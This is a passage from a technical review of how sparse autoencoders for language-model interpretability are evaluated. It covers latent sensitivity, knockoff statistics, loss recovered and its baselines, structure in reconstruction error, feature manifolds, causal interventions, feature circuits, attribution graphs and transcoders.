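Flaws in the new passages could explain why some failed to activate a latent, so human judges compared some of the new passages with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its usual ones, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Because these rates are close, most of the misses are genuine failures of the latent to activate, not the result of flawed passages.

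The 6% probably understates the problem for the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These exclusions removed about four fifths of the sample. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in seven types of SAE. Still, most of the latents they tested did well. They did not test frozen dictionaries, where the results could be informative because a random projection that happens to respond to some sports teams might well miss others.

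The other study deals with chance correlations. If a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a correlation with positive sentiment at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 1,600 will pass even if none is related to sentiment. Unlike the chance alignments in the probing example, these correlations would disappear on new data.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each variable an artificial twin. The twin has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but it contains no further information about the label. A classifier then receives all the latents and all the twins. For each latent j, the statistic is

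Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ⱼ its weight on the twin. If a latent is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M for information about sentiment, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 latents at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them should be false positives on average. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

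The second half of this conclusion goes too far. A latent that fails the test may have a link with sentiment too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences, or it may represent something else. The guarantee is also only approximate, because Enkhbayar built the twins as if the latents were normally distributed, while SAE latents are usually zero and never negative.

A latent can also pass the knockoff test without being a real unit. It passes if it predicts the label better than its knockoff copy does, and a random projection of a trained network's activations can do that if it points slightly towards sentiment. Knockoffs guard against correlations that exist only in the sample, but this correlation would also hold outside it, so a frozen random dictionary could pass too.

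### A narrower conclusion

Korznikov and colleagues ended the abstract of the February 2026 version of their frozen-baseline paper by writing that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". According to a summary posted with the paper, they are "barely better than random baselines".

In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Korznikov and colleagues instead conclude that current measures are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". They also report poor recovery of synthetic features for only three of the four types of SAE, whereas in the earlier abstract they described it as a problem for SAEs in general. Heap and colleagues had similarly narrowed their claim about random-weight networks, from a claim about SAEs to one about the scores.

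The comparisons support the narrower conclusion even without the soft-frozen decoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder came within 0.03 of a trained SAE on top-1 probing, but a close result on a weak measure doesn't show that the trained dictionary is wrong, and the trained SAE was clearly ahead on explained variance and five-latent probing. The later version of the paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail.

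## What the reconstruction leaves out

Explained variance separated trained SAEs from frozen dictionaries more clearly than the other measures did, but even trained SAEs fail to reproduce part of each activation. The completeness claim depends on whether the network needs the missing part. Explained variance can't show this, because it counts every squared error equally, whether or not later layers respond to it. Researchers therefore replace the activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting text.

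### Loss recovered and its baseline

A language model's prediction loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Deleting the activation raises this loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a value of 1 means the network predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than deleting the activation, and a negative value means it is worse.

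Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0 with its original activations, 11.0 with them deleted, and 3.4 with the SAE's reconstruction. The score is (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 7.6 / 8.0, or 95%.

The reconstruction sounds nearly complete by this measure because it is compared with deletion, a very lenient baseline. A loss of 11.0 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 60,000, roughly the same as guessing blindly from a large vocabulary. A predictor that ignored the context and knew only how common each token is might have a loss of 7.5, which would score 44%. The extra loss of 0.4 looks more serious as a probability because the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from 5.0% to 3.3%.

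The baseline also depends on what the researcher deletes. The residual stream carries everything earlier layers have computed, so deleting it breaks the network. An MLP layer only adds to that stream, and the network may still predict fairly well without it. If deleting an MLP layer raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0, a reconstruction that added the same 0.4 to the loss would score only 60%. Percentages from different parts of a network are therefore not comparable.

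Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the predictions stay the same. Suppose the next word is "tea", and the network gives "tea" a probability of 0.2 and "coffee" 0.7. If the reconstruction shifts the 0.7 from "coffee" to "gravel", the loss on this word doesn't change. A stricter measure is the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p ln(p/q),

which compares the original probabilities p with the new probabilities q over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical.

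### What the gap costs in training compute

Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in compute. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Reaching a loss of 3.0 then takes (3.4/3.0)²⁰ ≈ 12 times as much compute as reaching 3.4. In the example, using an SAE that recovers 95% of the loss would therefore raise the network's loss as much as cutting its training compute by more than nine tenths. The factor depends heavily on the exponent and would be only 3.5 if the exponent were −0.1.

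The best-known figures date from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and that one with 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%. Both scores are for the MLP layer of a one-layer network, where deleting the layer is a less extreme baseline. Bricken and colleagues warned that the percentages might mislead, because they expected a long tail of features, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last.

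*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) reports the effect of inserting a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against deleting the activations it reconstructs, but the resulting loss was what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper favours the compute figure because even a very poor account of a network's behaviour can score highly when compared with deletion. The compute figure also has limits, since two models with the same average loss can differ in what they do well.

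Newer SAEs may do better, but their developers seldom publish a comparable compute figure. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. It reports the raw increase in loss, which avoids the deletion baseline but doesn't show how much the increase matters. SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although they left a similar share of the variance unexplained. McDougall and colleagues consider it an open problem to measure how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

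Deletion was still a standard baseline in 2026, for instance in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Aligned Training*. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from the same year, reports that in the middle layers of larger language models, explained variance can be higher even though the reconstruction harms predictions more. It attributes this to the greater variance of the activations, which makes the same error look smaller. The experiment is small and informal, but it agrees with Delisle and Tan's finding that one dominant direction can inflate explained variance.

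### Patterns in the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the SAE missed only random noise. They studied 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear predictors to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

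Writing the error as e = x − x̂, they tried to predict two things:

‖e‖² ≈ a · x

e ≈ Bx

The vector a predicts only the size of the error. It generally explained 70% to 95% of the variation in that size, though less in the first and last few layers. The matrix B predicts the whole error vector and explained 15% to 72% of its variation, depending on the SAE.

Missing features would make both the squared length of an SAE's error and the error vector linearly predictable from the activation x. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction, the unit vector u, is perpendicular to all the others and whose strength is either 0 or 3. The resulting error is 3u when the feature is active and zero otherwise, so its squared length is 9 or 0. The dot product 3u · x takes the same values, so it predicts the squared length exactly. The matrix that projects x onto u gives the error vector.

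Shrinkage could also make the error predictable, because an SAE that returned 90% of every activation would leave an error of exactly 10% of that activation. Engels and colleagues checked this by comparing the directions of the predicted errors and the activations. Shrinkage alone would give a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured value was about 0.5.

They then split the error into the part that the linear map Bx predicts and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries had a smaller predictable part, but the remainder stayed about the same when the number of active latents (L0) was fixed. Allowing more active latents reduced the remainder. In other layers, larger dictionaries seemed to reduce it slightly.

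Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

e = missing features + dense signals + error introduced by the SAE.

The predictable part of the SAE's reconstruction error may consist mostly of missing features and dense signals, which are parts of the activation that have no sparse description. The remainder may be mostly introduced error, which arises when the SAE gets the direction or strength of a learned feature slightly wrong.

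They tested the split by training a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the remainder, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on auto-interpretability. Both differences fit the proposal but are modest, so the remainder probably contains some ordinary features too.

Engels and colleagues also built artificial activations from a real SAE's latents, so that they could control each source of error. When they added noise to the activations to imitate dense signals, their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount added. When they added noise to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error, the correlation was 0.90. But the method didn't work as expected on sums of 100,000 random directions, so its estimates depend on the assumption that the true features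 resemble SAE latents.

Both parts of the error affect the network's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma-2-9B, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. If their explanation is right, some of the lost performance comes from the SAE's mistakes on features it has already learned rather than from features it has missed.

### SAE errors and random errors

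Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the network uses.

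The random points may have been too easy a comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose later layers respond to only 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. A random error would have only about 7% (50/768) of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE error of the same size could lie mostly within them.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment with better baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They took the difference between two random activations and moved the original activation in that direction by the length of the SAE's error. The random activations were either real or artificial, with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline had moved the activation towards another activation, which partly subtracts the original and does extra damage.

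The reconstructions did much more harm than random errors in all directions, but generally about as much as the new baselines. The match was close in layer 6 and worse in some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Their result mostly removes the reason for thinking SAE errors are unusually harmful. But matching the baselines doesn't make the errors harmless, because moving an activation along the difference between two unrelated activations also changes what it represents.

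Large reconstruction errors can also have little effect. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the network's output as well as or instead of its activations, typically have large reconstruction errors but change the network's predictions little. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their SAEs with a related method that adds the KL divergence to the loss.

Small changes to a real activation barely affect the network's output, an effect that researchers call a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made by combining SAE latents. Giving them realistic statistical and geometric properties made them behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus. A list of latents therefore also leaves out something about how the network responds to an activation, though the missing information could be a rule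 about which latents go together rather than another feature.

### What could cause the error

Several causes could produce the same amount of unexplained variance, but they make different predictions:

| Possible cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Rare features that the SAE hasn't learned | Larger dictionaries reduce the error, and an SAE trained on the error finds readable latents |
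| Features that lie on curves or surfaces | Many latents crowd into the same few dimensions, and neighbouring directions have a cosine near 1 |
| Dense signals | The error persists as dictionaries grow, but a linear channel beside the sparse latents captures part of it |
| A weak encoder | A better search for active latents, with the same dictionary, reduces the error |

There is good evidence for missing features, since larger dictionaries do reduce the predictable error. But growth alone may not remove the rest. The OpenAI researchers found that their results fitted much better when they assumed an error that no dictionary size could eliminate. With k active latents, their formula for GPT-4 puts this minimum at

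exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

as a share of the variance. For k = 128 it is about 18%, while the formula's total for a dictionary of 16 million latents is about 23%. The minimum is an extrapolation to infinitely large dictionaries, so its exact value is uncertain. The researchers suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible cause.

Either dense signals or error introduced by the SAE itself would explain such a minimum. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to the SAE, which should help if dense signals are the cause. McDougall and colleagues made a similar change to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They added a direct linear path from input to output, which improved the fit at a given L0. At least in that setting, then, some of what the sparse latents captured poorly was a linear function of the input.

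The encoder probably causes only a small part of the error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that chooses latents step by step. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear remainder hardly changed. This test can't detect wrong directions in the dictionary, because both encoders use the same ones. Wrong directions could matter a lot. On the synthetic data with 3,200 features, several SAEs left about a third of the variance unexplained even though every feature was a single direction.

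### Features on curves and surfaces

A feature may need more than one direction. Days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. Engels and colleagues cite evidence of circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Researchers call a feature with such a shape a feature manifold.

An SAE can reconstruct a unit circle exactly with four latents pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with at most two active at a time. But a point halfway between two adjacent directions needs both latents at a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing at it would need only 1. An L1 penalty grows with this total, so the SAE can lower its loss by adding ever more latents around the circle. Those latents are then unavailable for other features, so a manifold like this one can cause errors in reconstructing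 those features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this as an allocation problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Each of an SAE's N latents should go to the feature where it reduces the average loss most. They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves one feature. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so frequencies fall faster with rank when α is larger.

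If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent per feature is enough. The SAE then learns the N most common features, and its excess loss falls in proportion to N^(−α). If every feature is a manifold, the loss on a feature with n latents might fall gradually instead, in proportion to n^(−β). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- When β is larger than α, extra latents on a common manifold soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N.
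- When β is smaller than α, common manifolds keep attracting latents, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about six times as many features. A single manifold can take up most of the latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature was a manifold, with β much smaller than α = 0.5. About 97 million of the 100 million latents went to that feature, and the SAE found only 3 million features in total. Each extra latent on the manifold reduced the loss only slightly, but it did so on many inputs, while a latent for a rare feature would have helped on almost none.

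Nobody knows whether this happens in language models, because α and β are unknown for real features. Michaud and colleagues found that the shape matters a great deal. SAEs trained on points at a fixed distance from the centre could keep benefiting from new latents, in some cases thousands, but they stopped benefiting early when the distance varied between 0.5 and 2. Real features probably vary in strength, so varying distances may be more realistic. They also measured how close neighbouring decoder directions are in real SAEs, but the results differed between language and vision models and didn't settle the question.

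A direct test would be to replace the latents on a suspected manifold with one unit that can represent the whole curve or surface. If the manifold was using up latents that could have represented rare features, an SAE of the same size should then find more of those features and have a lower error.

### Why random-weight networks can't serve as a baseline

Loss recovered, as noted for the Pythia experiments, has no useful meaning for a random-weight network, and its values can be absurd. Suppose such a network's loss is 10.90 normally, 10.82 with the activations deleted, and 10.80 with the reconstruction. The score is

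(10.82 − 10.80) / (10.82 − 10.90) = 0.02 / −0.08 = −25%.

The reconstruction is worse than deletion by the usual interpretation, even though it has the lowest loss of the three. A reconstruction with a loss of 10.98 would score 200%. The score's denominator is tiny and can be positive or negative.

KL divergence avoids the division used to calculate loss recovered, so it can measure whether a reconstruction preserves a random network's output. But that output contains no knowledge of language, so preserving it is a different task from preserving a trained network's output. High loss recovered is therefore evidence about how complete a trained network's dictionary is, and doesn't directly address whether training created the structure the SAE found.

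### How complete the dictionaries are

The strong form of the completeness claim is false for the SAEs with published compute estimates. Replacing GPT-4's activations with one SAE's reconstructions lost the equivalent of 90% of the model's pretraining compute, a large gap, even though the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to deleting the activations. Newer dictionaries may have narrowed the gap, but high explained variance or a high percentage of loss recovered wouldn't show that they have closed it.

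These figures usually come from replacing the activations at one place in the network. A complete account would need reconstructions at every layer, and their errors could accumulate. Small errors can also determine whether the network succeeds at a particular task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined a circuit (a set of connected components) that Gemma-2-2B uses to make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Removing the SAE errors in the residual stream eliminated the circuit's performance. The errors may carry information about the subject, or later layers may handle reconstructions badly. Restoring the predictable and nonlinear parts of the error separately could help distinguish these explanations.

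Loss recovered also doesn't measure how much people understand, because a latent contributes to the score whether or not anyone can interpret it. Bricken and colleagues suggested replacing each latent's activations with those predicted from its written description. In 2023, they estimated that doing this directly for 100,000 latents on one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000. The OpenAI researchers tried a cheaper version on GPT-2 small, predicting latents from simple patterns of tokens. These explanations preserved more of the network's performance than an account based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, but that is a low standard.

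There is good evidence that SAEs capture a large share of the variance, and enough information for a network to keep predicting text far better than it does with the layer deleted. That can be enough to detect a known concept if its latent works reliably, but not to show that a network lacks a concept. If a search through the latents finds nothing for deception, the relevant information may still be in the part of the activation that the SAE left out.

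## Evidence that a network uses the features it is said to have

Good reconstruction, readable latents and agreement between seeds are facts about the activations, and don't show what later layers do with a latent's direction. Bricken and colleagues realized that a latent's downstream effects provide an independent test, because SAE training uses only the activations, not the weights that come after them or the network's predictions. If a latent that fires on Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely, SAE training can't have produced the match, so it must come from the network.

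### Three tests of what a latent does

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. In a one-layer network, the path from the MLP neurons to the logits is nearly linear, so multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the weights along that path gives the latent's approximate effect on each token's logit, called a logit weight. For the Arabic latent, most logit weights are close to zero, but a small, separate group of tokens has much higher ones. These tokens appear to be Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them.

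To test typical latents, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude descriptions it had written based on where each latent fires, and asked whether the latent should promote certain tokens. Half of the tokens had high logit weights for that latent, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Where a latent fires therefore tends to match what it promotes, but there could still be many mismatches, since Claude would score 75% if it were always right about half of the latents and guessed about the rest.

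Logit weights can exaggerate a latent's influence. The weights may be too small to matter, or the latent may fire only where something else has already ruled out the tokens it promotes. Bricken and colleagues therefore also removed latents while the network was running. When they subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution throughout a passage, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop, which other scripts also use, got better.

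In the third test, they held a latent at a high value while the network generated text. For example, they gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue, and set the Arabic latent to its highest observed value. In such tests, the generated text matched the latents' descriptions.

These results are strong evidence that the latents are not just patterns in the text, because the text alone doesn't determine how the output weights act on a direction. The argument is weaker for the residual stream of a network that uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. There, a latent for "record" would tend to promote "record" even if every layer in between were random, because skip connections carry the embedding to the output. The one-layer model avoids this problem because its latents describe MLP neurons, which separate weights connect to the output.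 Still, Bricken and colleagues studied only where latents fire in their shuffled network. Running the 74% test on that network would supply a baseline for what latents promote.

### What an intervention can show

Suppose a later layer reads the activation through a vector w, so that its response is w · x. Removing latent j, which has strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ, changes the response by

−zⱼ (w · dⱼ).

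Any direction that isn't perpendicular to w has some effect, whether or not the network treats it as a unit.

The example of Cyrillic script and the Russian language shows how a wrong dictionary can pass tests that remove or amplify a feature. The true directions were f₁ = (1, 0) for the script and f₂ = (0, 1) for the language, and the wrong ones were g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (1, 2). Suppose a later layer promotes Cyrillic letters according to the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0). For the activation (2, 1), the true strengths are 2 and 1, while the wrong dictionary uses only g₁, with strength 1. Removing either f₁ or g₁ lowers the response by 2. A researcher who had labelled g₁ "Russian text in Cyrillic" would see the expected effect from removing it, and also from amplifying it.

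The effects of all the latents add up to the same total, apart from the constant, in any dictionary that reconstructs the activation exactly. How they divide that total is more informative. Among the true directions, only f₁ affects Cyrillic letters, whereas g₁ and g₂ both affect them. To show that a latent is one of the network's own units, a researcher must therefore show that it has a specific effect and that the rest of the network responds to it separately from other latents.

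Even the simpler conclusion that a direction matters requires controls. Any large enough change to an activation disturbs the output, so experiments should also test changes of the same size in other directions. Random directions can be too weak a control, as the GPT-2 experiments showed. Removing another latent that fires on the same token is a fairer control.

The values assigned to latents should also be realistic. Setting an Arabic latent to its maximum in the middle of a list of numbers may put the network in a state that no ordinary text produces, so its response may be little evidence of how it normally works. Taking the new value from a similar real passage reduces this risk.

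Finally, researchers should predict the effect before they look at the results. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so someone who searches all the changes afterwards will probably find some that fit the latent's description. A good prediction specifies what should change, in which direction, and what should stay the same. Even a correct prediction does not distinguish the trained dictionary from alternatives, since the soft-frozen decoders of Korznikov and colleagues matched trained SAEs on causal editing.

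### Predicting effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predicted each latent's effect from weights alone, without looking at any text. For latent i and token t, they calculated two scores:

input score = wᵢ · eₜ

output score = dᵢ · uₜ

Here wᵢ is the latent's encoder weights, eₜ is the token's embedding, dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction after normalization, and uₜ is the weights that produce the token's logit. The input score estimates which tokens activate the latent, and the output score estimates which tokens it promotes. Two further calculations measure how the latent can affect the next attention layer, either by changing what a token attends to in the context or by changing how strongly later tokens attend to it.

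Liu and Deng classed a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. One such latent in Gemma-2-9B had "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" among its top tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B met these criteria by output scores. The share depends on thresholds that they set at the median of one layer, so it is more useful for comparing layers than as an absolute figure.

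Judged by output scores, almost no latents in the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B were semantic, but more than half of those in the last layer were. Input scores showed the opposite pattern. So an accurate description of where an early latent fires can reveal little about which tokens it promotes. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for embeddings and outputs, input and output scores followed similar patterns across layers.

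To test the predictions, Liu and Deng sampled 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set each latent to zero on the passage where it fired most strongly, then measured the change in the logit of its top-scoring token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic latent of matched size from the same layer that fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. A change of 0.8 is enough to more than double a token's odds, or cut them by more than half, if the other logits stay the same.

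This experiment has most of the controls the earlier ones lacked, and zero is a realistic value for a latent. But Liu and Deng chose the semantic latents because their directions line up with particular output tokens, then measured the effect on those same tokens. The comparison latents lacked this advantage. The result mainly confirms that later layers do not cancel the direct effect. An artificial direction that pointed towards the output weights for "ice" would presumably promote "ice" too, even though the network does not use it as a unit.

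### Circuits made of latents

A more demanding approach is to explain a whole behaviour as a chain of latents. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer, then compared pairs of sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure m was the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". The effect of a latent is

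effect = m(first sentence, with the latent's value taken from the second) − m(first sentence).

The replacement value comes from a real, nearly identical sentence, so it is realistic. Measuring every latent this way would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They kept the latents with large estimated effects as the circuit and set everything else to its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is

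faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every part has its average value. A circuit that reproduces the full network's performance scores 1.

Marks and colleagues found that circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the network's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Deleting a few nodes from the full network destroyed its performance on the task, while getting the same effect with neurons required deleting hundreds. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because latents in earlier layers respond to specific words that may not occur in the test sentences.

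The comparison with neurons is uneven because some nodes in these circuits aren't latents. To keep the network working, Marks and colleagues added a node for each SAE's reconstruction error. Each error node is an entire vector (512 numbers in Pythia-70M) and can carry any information the SAE missed. They acknowledged this problem and also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged performance, while removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that error nodes also distort comparisons between SAEs, because they can supply the information a worse SAE misses. Without error nodes, a better SAE gives a more faithful circuit of the same size.

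Circuits small enough for people to read explain less of the model's behavior. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues limited the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of it, and a last group promotes the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

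A second experiment is better evidence that descriptions of latents match how the network uses them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could tell the professions apart by gender alone. They found a circuit of 67 latents behind its decisions, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women. They then set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from each profession.

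| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept-based method without an SAE | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
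| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A gender accuracy of 50% is ideal, because it means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender. The person chose the latents using only descriptions and examples, and removing them had the predicted effect. Deleting a random set probably wouldn't have raised accuracy on professions so much. Still, the experiment concerns a broad concept spread over dozens of latents, so it doesn't test whether each latent is a separate unit. A similar automated test also proved unreliable in the audit of SAE benchmarks.

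Small circuits may not be specific to SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small. If several ways of dividing up an activation give small circuits, then finding a small circuit is weak evidence that the network uses the features in it.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended circuit analysis to larger models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, using cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Together, the latents approximate the MLPs and can replace them in the network.

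When Ameisen and colleagues made this replacement throughout an 18-layer model, using 10 million latents, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original model had predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, the latents alone often don't reproduce the network's behaviour.

An attribution graph uses arrows to show how strongly each latent contributes to later latents and to the output on a particular prompt. To build one, researchers add the latents' errors back in and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting output matches the network's exactly, but only because the errors make up the difference, so the match isn't evidence that the latents explain the behaviour.

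The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to errors. Ameisen and colleagues published a graph for a single prompt that scored 0.61. A graph of the same prompt built from ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.37. Pruning a graph to a readable size removes about 90% of its nodes and about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

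Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing latents in the original network. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent, so the arrows do predict real effects. They also made the same change in the original network and in the graph's model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

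An example from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how specific the predictions can be. In the graph for 36 + 59, some latents track the last digits and others track the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and the final 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The model seems to use both paths, although the graph doesn't fully predict what happens when latents in one are suppressed.

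These interventions usually reversed the sign of a latent's value, although latents are never negative in normal operation. They also held attention fixed, which hides any effect the latent has on attention. The original graphs did not show why attention moves information from one token to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

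A graph can also predict the right answer through steps that differ from the network's. For a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce one another. A cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated latents, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the merged graph is unfaithful if the network contains that chain.

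### Training on what a layer computes

Ordinary SAEs learn their directions without taking the network's computation into account. Transcoders are one alternative. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two on MLP layers of several models. On Gemma-2-2B, transcoders with an extra linear path scored 84.6% on the fuzzing test, compared with 80.5% for SAEs, and raised the network's loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60%. These results suggest that the units that best describe a layer's function differ from those that best describe its output. The higher fuzzing scores don't prove this, because fuzzing tests only where latents fire.

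In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues directly tested the connection between latents. They trained two TopK SAEs at once, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. The SAEs turn the MLP into a function from input latents to output latents. The first SAE's decoder converts the input latents into an activation, the MLP processes it, and the second SAE's encoder converts the result into output latents.

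The Jacobian J of this function is a table of sensitivities. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j).

If most entries are near zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and a person has some chance of following the computation. The training loss rewards this:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

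The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs, and the third penalises connections between their latents. With λ = 0, the loss gives two ordinary SAEs.

A full Jacobian between two SAEs with 32,000 latents each would have about a billion entries per token. With TopK, only k latents are active in each SAE, so at most k² entries can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues used k = 32, which leaves at most 1,024 nonzero entries, and derived a formula that computes them with a few matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs this way took 72 minutes on Pythia-70M, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

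The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. At λ = 0.5 on Pythia-410M, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs, and auto-interpretability scores were similar. Above λ = 1, reconstruction got worse, mainly for the output SAE. In one strongly connected pair, both latents fired just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't".

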